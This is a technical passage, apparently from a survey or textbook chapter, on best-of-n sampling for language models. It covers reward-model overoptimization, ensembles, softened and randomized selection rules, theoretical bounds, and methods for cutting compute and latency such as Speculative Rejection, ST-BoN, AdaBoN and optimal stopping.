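Gui and colleagues tested a version of steps 3 and 4 that reduced n only where the top of the ranking looked bad. On held-out prompts, this raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations and by an average of 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as their check did, so poor ranking within prompts is a reason to suspect a reward model even before plotting a curve. The spread of the scores, without any gold measure, predicted the failures poorly.

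If a reward model fails only on the top thousandth of responses, a pool of 64 samples will contain one of those responses for about 6% of prompts, and a pool of 1,000 will contain one for about 63%. So even if answer quality is still rising at n = 64, that doesn't justify deploying n = 1,000.

The human comparison in step 5 matters most when the gold measure is a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the final system with human judgments kept out of training, together with adversarial prompts and safety tests. If the candidates for n = 16 are among those for n = 64, both settings return the same response on a quarter of prompts, and people need to judge only the rest. Differences near the peak are small, and 1,000 comparisons measure a win rate only to within about three percentage points. If people can't tell the settings apart, the smaller n is the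 better choice because it uses less compute.

When labels are too expensive to collect for every kind of request, Yano and colleagues offer a rule that uses only the scores. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of the candidates drawn so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated crossover, but never before 32 samples. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples. It can't prevent a decline that starts before n = 32, and it assumes that correct answers score higher on average.

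### Warning signs in use

After launch, a developer can track some changes in the answers without collecting new gold labels. An increase in length is the easiest to measure, but it is a problem only if people stop preferring the longer answers. The developer should check repeated phrases, heavy formatting and unearned confidence in the same way.

A second reward model, not used for selection, can give another warning. Under the normal model, its average score for the selected responses should rise in proportion to the first one's. Suppose that at n = 4 the selected responses average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on the first reward model and 0.6 on the second. At n = 64 these averages should be about 2.34 and 1.36. If the second reward model's average is only 1.0, the two models agree less among the highest scores than elsewhere, and people should read those responses.

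Checking one reward model against a second is supported more by reasoning than by experiment. If their scores diverge, the second model may be the one that is wrong. Two models trained on similar data can also overrate the same responses, so they may keep agreeing while quality falls. Divergence is therefore a reason to collect new human ratings near the current n, but agreement doesn't justify raising n without those ratings.

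## Selection rules that allow for reward model error

Lowering n limits the damage from reward model errors, but it gives up good candidates that a larger pool would contain. A developer can instead keep the larger pool and change how the system picks from it. Plain best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by up to n, so a rare, badly overrated response becomes more likely to be selected as n grows. Other selection rules either correct the scores before taking the maximum or limit how much a response's probability can increase.

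### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of k reward models that all score the same candidates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores *r*_1 to *r*_k:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{j} r_j,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_j r_j,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=r_{\text{mean}}-c\cdot\frac1k\sum_j\,(r_j-r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

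The system then returns the candidate with the highest combined score. The mean and the worst case need no tuning. With the mean, one reward model that wildly overrates a response can still get it selected. The worst case uses the lowest score from any member, so it fails only if every member overrates the response. The variance penalty lowers the score of responses on which the members disagree, and the developer must choose its weight, c.

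These rules can pick different answers from the same pool. The scores below are invented, with c = 0.5.

| Candidate | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.6, 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| B | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.80 |
| C | 1.5, 2.4, 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| D | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| E | −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

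The mean selects A, the worst case selects B and the variance penalty selects C. The mean's choice is wrong if the third reward model's low score for A reflects a real fault, but if that score is simply an error, the other two rules reject the best answer.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. At n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models beat the average single model's gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimization up to that n, but the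 mean did when the labels were noisy.

Those percentages overstate what a careful developer would gain, because they compare results at a fixed, very large n, where single reward models had already overoptimized. A developer with one reward model could have used a smaller n. The finding that quality held up over a wide range of n is more useful. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five, and many values of c worked about equally well.

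Scoring 16 candidates takes 80 passes with an ensemble of five reward models, compared with 16 for a single model, but the language model generates no extra text. *Disagreement-aware* selection can reduce the number of passes by using more scorers only when the decision is close. Landesberg's 2026 experiment applied this idea with a single judge by rescoring the top two candidates. With an ensemble, one model could score all 16 candidates and the other four could score only its top four, which takes 32 passes. However, a good candidate that the first model ranked below fourth could not be selected.

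The models in an ensemble can also share most of their network, which reduces the computation needed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, or heads, and found that reinforcement learning against it reached a gold reward similar to that reached with three separate models. The result may not carry over to best-of-n.

Combining scores also creates a problem because each reward model has its own arbitrary offset for each prompt. The offset doesn't affect the mean rule's choice, because it adds the same amount to every candidate. It can change the choice under the other two rules, since a member with a low enough offset will supply the minimum for every candidate. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each preference pair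 towards a sum of zero. A developer using reward models trained by someone else can instead subtract each model's average score over the candidates for a prompt. If the models use different scales, their scores need rescaling too.

### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. Suppose each score is the gold reward plus an error common to all members and an error of the member's own, all independent and normal, with variances of 1, *s*² and *e*². The correlation between the average of k scores and the gold reward is then

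$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2+e^2/k}}$$

Suppose gold reward has variance 1, and the error shared by all the models (variance *s*²) and each model's separate error (variance *e*²) both have variance 0.5. The correlation between the average score and gold reward is then 0.71 for one model, 0.79 for five and 0.82 for infinitely many. At n = 16, the expected gain in gold reward is 1.25 standard deviations with one model and 1.40 with five, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.44. If the models' errors were entirely separate, the gain with five models would be 1.61. The variance penalty doesn't help with shared error, because models that make the same mistake agree.

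To measure how much reward models have in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two built on different pretrained models chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reward models scored an answer higher when they shared a pretrained model with the reward model that had chosen it, so using them to check that choice gives too favourable a result.

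Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both beat single reward models. Developers rarely pretrain several models for this purpose, but they can combine reward models built on different families of language model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the ensemble's minimum score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, so the success of worst-case selection in Coste and colleagues' experiment may not hold in general.

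Even the more varied ensembles failed in some ways, because every member had learned the same bias from the same human preference data. Summarizers optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those optimized for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Coste and colleagues couldn't have observed this kind of failure, because the same gold model labelled the training data and judged the results, so any human bias it had learned would have counted as quality. Ensembles therefore protect well against random error in training but poorly against faults in the data.

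### Picking less greedily from one set of scores

*Regularized best-of-n* adds a bonus for candidates that are typical of the reference model. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) takes its bonus from minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that returns the candidate most similar on average to the rest. A rule of this kind has the form

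$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\;\Big[r(x,y_i)+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(y_i,y_j)\Big]$$

where *s* measures the similarity of two texts. The developer must choose the similarity measure and the weight β, which depends on the scale of the scores. The extra cost is 120 comparisons for 16 candidates, which is small if *s* compares precomputed numerical summaries of the texts. The bonus works against strange responses that the reward model overrates. It does nothing about a fault that most candidates share, and it counts against an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good. Sriraman and Block place this rule, along with pessimistic rules based on estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, among fixes whose proven guarantees don't improve substantially on plain best-of-n.

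*Soft best-of-n* replaces the maximum with a weighted lottery. It returns candidate *i* with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda r(x,y_j)}}$$

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. The rule adds almost no computation, but the developer has to set both n and λ. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling λ. Replacing each score with its quantile among the reference model's responses removes this dependence on scale. It also limits the risk from reward model error, because as n grows, the rule multiplies the probability of even the top-ranked response by only about λ, once λ is more than about 3, whereas plain best-of-n multiplies it by n.

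*Best-of-Poisson*, introduced in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keeps the maximum but makes the number of samples random. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-n factor n·*u*^(n−1) over the possible values of n gives the factor by which the rule multiplies the probability of a response at quantile *u*:

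$$q_\mu(u)=(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Best-of-Poisson sampling comes close to the exponential reweighting that is the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. When quantiles are used as rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average reward. A developer can therefore approximate different penalty weights by changing its parameter μ, without training a model for each.

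However, Best-of-Poisson is no safer than plain best-of-n when the reward model is faulty. At μ = 15 it draws 16 samples on average and returns a response from the top 1% of the proxy ranking about 15% of the time, the same as best-of-16. In experiments, its gold reward rose and then fell, just as it did with plain best-of-n. The random number of samples also makes the computation per prompt less predictable.

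### Setting the parameter with HedgeTune

The same paper provides *HedgeTune*, a procedure for choosing n, λ or μ. It needs a one-time sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles, estimates the average gold reward *g*(*u*) at each quantile and looks for the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. For plain best-of-n, this is the value of n that solves

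$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor 1 + n·log *u* is negative below the quantile *e*^(−1/n) and positive above it, so a slightly larger n makes responses above that quantile more likely and the rest less likely. At n = 16, this boundary is the 94th percentile. The equation holds when the gold reward gained above the boundary equals the gold reward lost below it. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that proxy quantile and gold reward have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns, so λ should rise until a higher proxy score no longer predicts a better answer among them.

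For plain best-of-n, HedgeTune solves the same problem as plotting gold reward against n and finding the peak, so it adds little for a developer who already has the curve. The search also relies on the curve having a single turning point. The paper claims this holds for any bounded gold reward, but if *g* rises and falls several times along the ranking, the curve can turn more than once and the search may stop at a lower peak or a trough.

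In a synthetic test, the proxy was exact except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With 5% of responses affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved a gold reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic test trained proxies on labels from a gold reward model and used them to select from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. There, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline. It therefore beat plain best-of-n when n was too large, but this is not evidence of a large gain over plain best-of-n at its best n. Where a proxy misranked responses throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

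### Is plain best-of-n good enough?

Two theoretical papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether best-of-n is optimal. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that plain best-of-n can be suboptimal even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Huang and colleagues measure reward model error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and gold rewards over the reference model's responses. They judge a rule by how far its expected gold reward falls short of a *comparator*, any distribution over responses that one would like to match. The difficulty of matching it depends on C, the comparator's average ratio of its own probability for a response to the reference model's. A comparator that draws only from the best 1% of responses has C = 100. For any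 selection rule, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least ε√C/4. For plain best-of-n with enough samples, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's.

The second term grows with n. To see why, suppose the reward model overrates one response in n by Δ and is right about the rest. The mean squared error is then Δ²/n, so an error of ε² allows Δ to be as large as ε√n. A pool of n samples contains at least one overrated response about 63% of the time, and best-of-n will tend to return it. With ε = 0.05 and n = 64, a reward model that looks accurate on average could overrate such a response by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

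With the best choice of n, the upper bound on best-of-n's shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n can do no better. The ideal bound is proportional to ε. Ignoring the other factors, ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the ideal.

Their alternative, which they call *InferenceTimePessimism*, reaches the ideal rate. It penalises the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, a measure that punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The rule aims to multiply each response's probability by

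$$w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\tau}{\beta}\Big\}$$

Responses that score below the threshold τ are never returned, and above it the weight grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially. The system scores n candidates and finds the τ at which the average weight is 1. It then applies rejection sampling, accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. The developer tunes the parameter β. If the system reuses the same candidates for both steps, the only additional computation is a sort and some arithmetic. However, the guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε samples, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-n. Once n is large enough for a given β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

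Sriraman and Block measure error by ε_pw, the rate at which the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two ordinary responses is better, and they judge a rule by its win rate. Best-of-n's win rate falls short of a comparator's by at most a constant times n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw), plus a term for the part of the comparator that can't be reproduced with n samples. They prove that no other rule can improve on the best trade-off between these two terms by more than a logarithmic factor.

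Too large an n still causes overoptimization in this analysis, so they add a rule of their own:

$$\hat y \sim \text{Uniform}\big(\text{the } \lceil n/M\rceil \text{ candidates with the highest scores}\big)$$

With n = 64 and M = 16, the system picks at random from the top four responses. No response becomes more than 16 times as likely as in a single draw, which is also the limit for best-of-16. With a perfect reward model, the win rate against a single draw is 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, a gain of about two percentage points for four times the samples. The main advantage is that n can keep growing while M holds the risk constant. The rule needs no more computation than plain best-of-n, but M needs tuning, and so far only proofs support the rule.

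Applied to the mean scores of the five candidates above, the randomised rules aim for the following probabilities.

| Candidate | Mean score | Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | Chi-squared rule, β = 1 | Random choice from the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 1.8 | 18% | 22% | 0% |
| C | 2.2 | 26% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 1.1 | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| E | 0.1 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

### Why the two results are compatible

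The theorems make different assumptions about the reward model. Doubling every score leaves ε_pw unchanged but can make the squared error very large. If many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors can reorder them, making ε_pw large while the squared error stays close to zero.

Expected reward and win rate also measure losses differently. Suppose the best 0.1% of responses have a gold reward of 10 and all others have one between 0 and 1. Returning a response at the 99th percentile instead of one of the best lowers the reward by at least 9 but the win rate by only about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n is suboptimal in cases that rely on rare responses with large differences in reward, which barely affect win rate. The ranking of the methods can reverse when they are judged by win rate. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the best chi-squared rule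 has a shortfall many times that of the best top-fraction rule.

On tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are equivalent up to a constant factor, and a well-chosen n is enough according to both papers. The disagreement therefore concerns open-ended answers, where the choice of measure depends on what the developer values. Win rate is a reasonable goal if users mostly compare two acceptable answers. If one terrible answer outweighs many small improvements, expected reward is the better measure, and Huang and colleagues' warning applies.

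Their experiments don't resolve the question, because all the main ones used tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. They sampled answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of mathematics and chemistry questions, and used four reward models to select among the answers. The table shows how much selecting with the smallest and largest reward models changed accuracy compared with drawing a single answer.

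| Task | Reward model | Plain best-of-n, n = 8,192 | Chi-squared rule, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | OASST, 1.4 billion | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +21.7% | +26.7% |

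The chi-squared rule did better than plain best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. In the other four, plain best-of-n led by less than one percentage point. But β was tuned for this comparison while n was fixed at 8,192, far more samples than most systems would use. Sriraman and Block, looking at the same paper's results, conclude that best-of-n with the best n mostly did better than the chi-squared rule or needed fewer samples. The experiments support the claim that the chi-squared rule is robust when n is too large, but they don't show that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

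### When tuning n is enough

For most systems that draw up to a few dozen samples, measuring how the gold score changes with n and choosing n accordingly is probably enough. Gui and colleagues found few declines below n = 32 outside programming. Every alternative rule with a parameter also needs gold scores to set that parameter well, and a developer who has those scores can use them to choose n instead.

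A different rule is worth testing in three situations. If gold reward already falls at a small n, an ensemble of unrelated reward models is the natural first choice, because it can improve the ranking itself, while the randomised rules only limit reliance on it. If n varies with server load or between prompts, a rule with a fixed limit, such as M, avoids retuning each time. If prompts differ so much that no single n suits them all, limiting the damage may be worth a slightly lower average.

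The comparison needs no new samples. In a pool of N responses sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the weight of the *i*-th response's gold score under a random choice from the top *m* of n candidates is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\binom{N-i}{j-1}\binom{i-1}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With *m* = 1, this is the subset estimator for plain best-of-n. For an ensemble, the developer sorts the pool by the combined score and uses the same weights. As when choosing n, the developer should tune and test on separate prompts, and should run plain best-of-n at its own best n for comparison. The developer should also compare an ensemble with a single reward model that uses the same amount of computation, with either more samples or a larger scorer.

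## Reducing the number of samples and the waiting time

A best-of-n system generates n responses and shows the user one. A developer can reduce the computation by stopping weak responses before they are complete, or by generating fewer responses when more would add little. Training the language model to reproduce the selected responses removes the need to generate extra ones for each prompt, but it changes the model's weights.

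### What one request costs

The example in the table is a request with a 1,000-token prompt and responses that average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. The reference model and the reward model both have the size and architecture of Llama-3-8B.

| | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens the reference model processes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Response tokens it generates | 400 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
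| Tokens the reward model reads | none | 22,400 | 89,600 |
| Reference model's working memory, in gigabytes | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Average length of the longest response, in tokens | 400 | 577 | 634 |

A language model processes the prompt before it generates any text, storing intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache*. Every candidate has the same prompt, so a server can process it once and reuse the cache for all of them. With 16 candidates and a 1,000-token prompt, the model then processes 1,000 prompt tokens instead of 16,000.

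Generation is slower because the model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory at each step. With only a few responses in progress, this reading takes most of the time and leaves part of the GPU's computing capacity idle, as Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. Candidates generated together can share each reading of the weights, so generating 16 takes much less than 16 times as long as generating one.

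A scalar reward model processes a finished response in a single pass, which takes much less time per token than generation. But it repeats the prompt for each candidate, so with long prompts it can process more tokens than the reference model does. If the prompt comes before the response, the reward model can also process the prompt once and reuse that computation for every candidate. At n = 16, with a 1,000-token prompt and 400-token responses, this reduces its total from 22,400 tokens to 7,400.

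For this model, the cache grows by about 0.13 megabytes with every token of every candidate. That is modest for short answers, but 64 responses of 4,000 tokens each would need about 34 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. Sun and colleagues could run at most 120 responses at once on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

If all the candidates run in parallel, the wait depends on the longest one. For normally distributed lengths, the longest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which in this example makes the wait 44% longer than for a single response. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives two more reasons why larger batches take longer. Each step slows down when more responses are in progress, and on a full server some candidates can't start until others finish. In the worst case, the wait approaches the sum of the generation times.

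Best-of-n also prevents streaming. A chatbot can display a single response as the model writes it, but best-of-n can't show any text until the system has chosen a response. At 50 tokens per second, a user of best-of-16 waits about 12 seconds before anything appears.

### Dropping weak candidates partway through

A reward model can score an unfinished response, and a low score suggests that the finished response won't be the one selected. If a system starts 16 candidates, scores them halfway through and drops the lower-scoring half, it generates the equivalent of 12 full responses in total. The risk is that it drops a response that starts badly but ends well.

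How often the system drops the candidate that would have won depends on the correlation between partial and final scores. If the two are jointly normal, this happens about 6% of the time at a correlation of 0.7 and about 16% of the time at 0.5. The average final score falls by only about 0.02 standard deviations in the first case and 0.07 in the second, because the next-best candidate usually survives. Running best-of-12, which generates the same number of tokens, would lower it by 0.14.

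Sun and colleagues built Speculative Rejection on this idea. It uses the GPU memory that is free early in generation, when the key-value cache is nearly empty and many more candidates fit than at the end.

1. Start far more responses than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. Generate until the memory is almost full.
3. Score every response with the reward model. Unfinished responses receive a partial score and finished ones a final score.
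4. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α, which frees memory for the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining response is complete, then return the one with the highest final score.

With α = 0.5, five rounds reduce 4,000 candidates to 125. A larger α ends generation sooner but drops more late bloomers.

Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end, to show that partial scores help predict final ones. If they had dropped every response whose partial score was below the eventual winner's, they would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. However, a real system can't know that cut-off in advance, and a single prompt is weak evidence about others. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary between prompts, and suggest adjusting the rejection rate α to match.

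In the main experiment, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with those of best-of-120.

| Reference model | Win rate of best-of-960 | Win rate of best-of-3,840 | Win rate of Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 59.2% | 73.6% |
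| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.4% | 53.4% | 55.5% |

On Llama-3-8B, quadrupling n from 960 to 3,840 made no difference, yet Speculative Rejection scored 14 points higher than best-of-n at either setting. This is surprising, because a method that only approximated best-of-n with less compute and a slightly larger n would be unlikely to gain so much. Perhaps early rejection changes which answers win by favouring those that are good from the first lines, but the experiment doesn't test this.

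Most deployed systems resemble the last row, where the reference model already follows instructions. The gain was small because the model wrote shorter answers, which led to fewer rounds of rejection. The hardware saving is also less certain than it looks, because Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library function and their own method with a purpose-built inference system. In a separate test, they attribute an unexpectedly large speed-up on Mistral-7B partly to the library's inefficient handling of that model.

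At n = 16 with short answers, memory would never fill up, so the method as designed would never drop any candidates. With a small n, a developer would have to choose the cut-off points by length instead. A developer who uses the savings to run thousands of candidates should first check for overoptimization at that n.

Reward models learn from complete responses, so they may misjudge a fragment. For instance, a careful answer that opens with a qualification can look evasive after 50 tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict the expected final score from any point in a response, which would address the problem.

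### Choosing within the first few dozen tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced *ST-BoN* (Self-Truncation Best-of-N) in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. It cuts candidates only once, much earlier, and keeps just one. It uses no reward model and relies on agreement among the candidates' *hidden states*, the numbers that each layer of the reference model computes for each token.

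The system first generates all n candidates until no two are identical. From then on, it computes a single number *F* for each candidate at every step. To do this, it averages the hidden states of each layer over the tokens so far, which gives one point per layer, and measures how sharply the path through these points bends. It then finds the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(F_i-F_j)^2$$

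This is always the candidate whose *F* is closest to the average of all n. The system repeats the comparison over 20 more tokens, keeps the candidate that ranked first most often, and stops the others.

In an example from the paper, the candidates diverged after 18 tokens and the final answer had 359. With 16 candidates of that length, the system would generate 929 tokens instead of 5,744, a saving of 84%. Wang and colleagues estimate the reduction in peak cache memory as

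$$1-\max\left\{\frac{\bar c}{\bar T},\ \frac1n\right\}$$

where *c̄* is the average number of tokens before the candidates all differ and *T̄* is the average length of a full response. By this formula the reduction passes 90% at n of about 10. The formula leaves out the 20 extra tokens that every candidate generates, though. In the example, including them lowers the largest possible reduction from 95% to 89%. Measured waiting time fell by nearly half.

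Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 70 billion on four sets of reasoning questions. At the same n, ST-BoN was about as accurate as selection among complete responses. It was slightly worse on competition mathematics, especially compared with a reward model trained for mathematics. On the other three sets, it often did better when n was at least 10, but the mathematical reward model was a weak baseline outside mathematics.

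They also report the computing resources needed to reach a given accuracy, measured as memory multiplied by time. ST-BoN used less than twice the resources of one greedy response, while selection among complete responses used 7 times as much without a reward model and 10 times as much with one. Because the measure multiplies memory by time, halving both reduces it to a quarter.

The risk of dropping responses that start poorly but end well is greater here than with Speculative Rejection, because the system decides before most of the answer exists. After about 40 tokens, a response often contains little more than an outline of its steps, and an arithmetic slip 200 tokens later can't affect the choice. Accuracy on competition mathematics, which had the longest answers, kept improving as the researchers lengthened the 20-token window. Choosing by agreement also favours the typical approach over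 a correct but unusual one. Still, in tests with five candidates, the hidden-state measure picked right answers much more often than random choice, whereas comparing the candidates' wording did no better than chance.

ST-BoN requires access to the language model's hidden states, which providers of closed models don't offer. It also can't select for a preference that agreement among the model's own samples doesn't reflect, so it can replace a reward model only on some tasks.

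### Giving more samples to the prompts that need them

Extra samples help some prompts more than others, so a system can get more from a shared sample budget by dividing it unequally. In an example from *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026), one prompt has a 95% chance of a good answer per sample, another has a 5% chance, and the system can draw 50 samples in total. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with a good answer is 1.72. If the system instead draws 10 for each and gives the remaining 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a good answer, the expected number rises to 1.87.

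AdaBoN applies this idea to a batch of prompts that share a budget. For example, five prompts with a budget of 120 samples per prompt would share 600 samples.

1. Draw 90 samples for each prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small normal curve over every observed score and adding the curves together.
3. Simulate how much the best score would rise with one more sample, two more, and so on.
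4. Assign the remaining 150 samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.
5. Draw these samples together and return the best response for each prompt.

Assigning samples one at a time gives the best division of the samples when the estimated gains are exact, because each extra sample from the same distribution adds no more to the expected maximum than the one before. Estimation and allocation took less than a tenth of a second on average, and the system waits for only two rounds of generation.

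Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of four language models and three reward models, with 50 batches of five prompts each. They counted how often AdaBoN earned a higher total reward on a batch than dividing the same number of samples equally among the prompts. The median win rate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the combination, and 50% would mean no advantage. Larger batches let the method move samples between more prompts, and its win rate rose by as much as 15 percentage points when the batch size increased from 3 to 20 prompts.

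They also describe AdaBoN as competitive with equal divisions that use 20% more samples. To measure this, they added up the probabilities that AdaBoN did at least as well as each equal division from 1 to 240 samples per prompt. The medians were between 148 and 153. But an equal division of 120 samples per prompt would score roughly 130 or more on this measure, because fewer samples sometimes produce a better result by luck. The true saving is therefore probably smaller than 20%.

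In 2024, Damani and colleagues proposed an earlier method that decides how many samples each prompt gets before drawing any. As Raman and colleagues describe it, a trained model predicts from the prompt how much each additional sample would raise the reward, and the system divides a shared budget according to these predictions. All the samples can then run in one round, which keeps the wait short. But developers must retrain the predictor whenever the subject area, language model, decoding strategy or budget changes. Raman and colleagues also argue that the method suits large batches with small budgets per prompt, and that it brought no significant improvement at large budgets. They propose a competing method and did not run this one themselves, so their criticism needs independent confirmation.

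Neither approach saves samples for a chatbot that receives one prompt at a time. With a batch of one, AdaBoN gives the whole budget to the only prompt, so it draws as many samples as plain best-of-n but takes two rounds.

Manvi and colleagues, also in 2024, fine-tuned a language model to estimate the chance that its current answer would beat or tie with a fresh one. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the system draws increasingly large batches until this estimate passes a fixed threshold. The method works for a single prompt, and the language model scores its own answers. But the number of rounds isn't known in advance, and sampling will stop too early if the model overrates its answers.

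### When to stop drawing

After each sample for a prompt, the decision is whether another is worth the extra compute and time. Economists call this the *Pandora's box* problem. A searcher pays a fee to open each box, which holds a reward of unknown size, and may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far. Martin Weitzman solved the problem in the 1970s for known reward distributions. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies it to language models, treating each response as a box.

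The solution is simplest when percentiles replace scores. Write *u* for the best percentile so far, as a number between 0 and 1. The next response's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so it beats *u* with probability 1 − *u*, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − *u*)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − *u*)²/2. If each draw costs *c* on the same scale, drawing is worthwhile while the gain exceeds *c*, and the system should stop once

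$$u \ge 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

With *c* = 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. Each draw has a one in ten chance of passing it, so the system needs 10 draws on average. The returned response is equally likely to come from anywhere in the top tenth, so its expected percentile is 0.95. Best-of-n has an expected percentile of n/(n+1), so it would need 19 draws to match this.

| Cost per draw | Stop at percentile | Average draws | Expected percentile | Fixed n for the same result | Chance of needing more than twice the average |
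|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 19 | 12% |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 39 | 13% |

A stopping rule that draws N samples on average can at best match a fixed n of 2N − 1 on this measure, so it always saves less than half the samples, even with perfect knowledge of the score distribution.

The rule also limits the harm from an unreliable reward model. At a threshold of 0.9, it returns a random response from the top tenth, so no response becomes more than 10 times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-19 can make a response 19 times as likely. If the reward model fails in its top percentile, the stopping rule returns one of those responses 10% of the time, compared with 17% for best-of-19. But the stopping rule's KL divergence from the reference model is slightly larger, at 2.30 nats against 2.00 for best-of-19.

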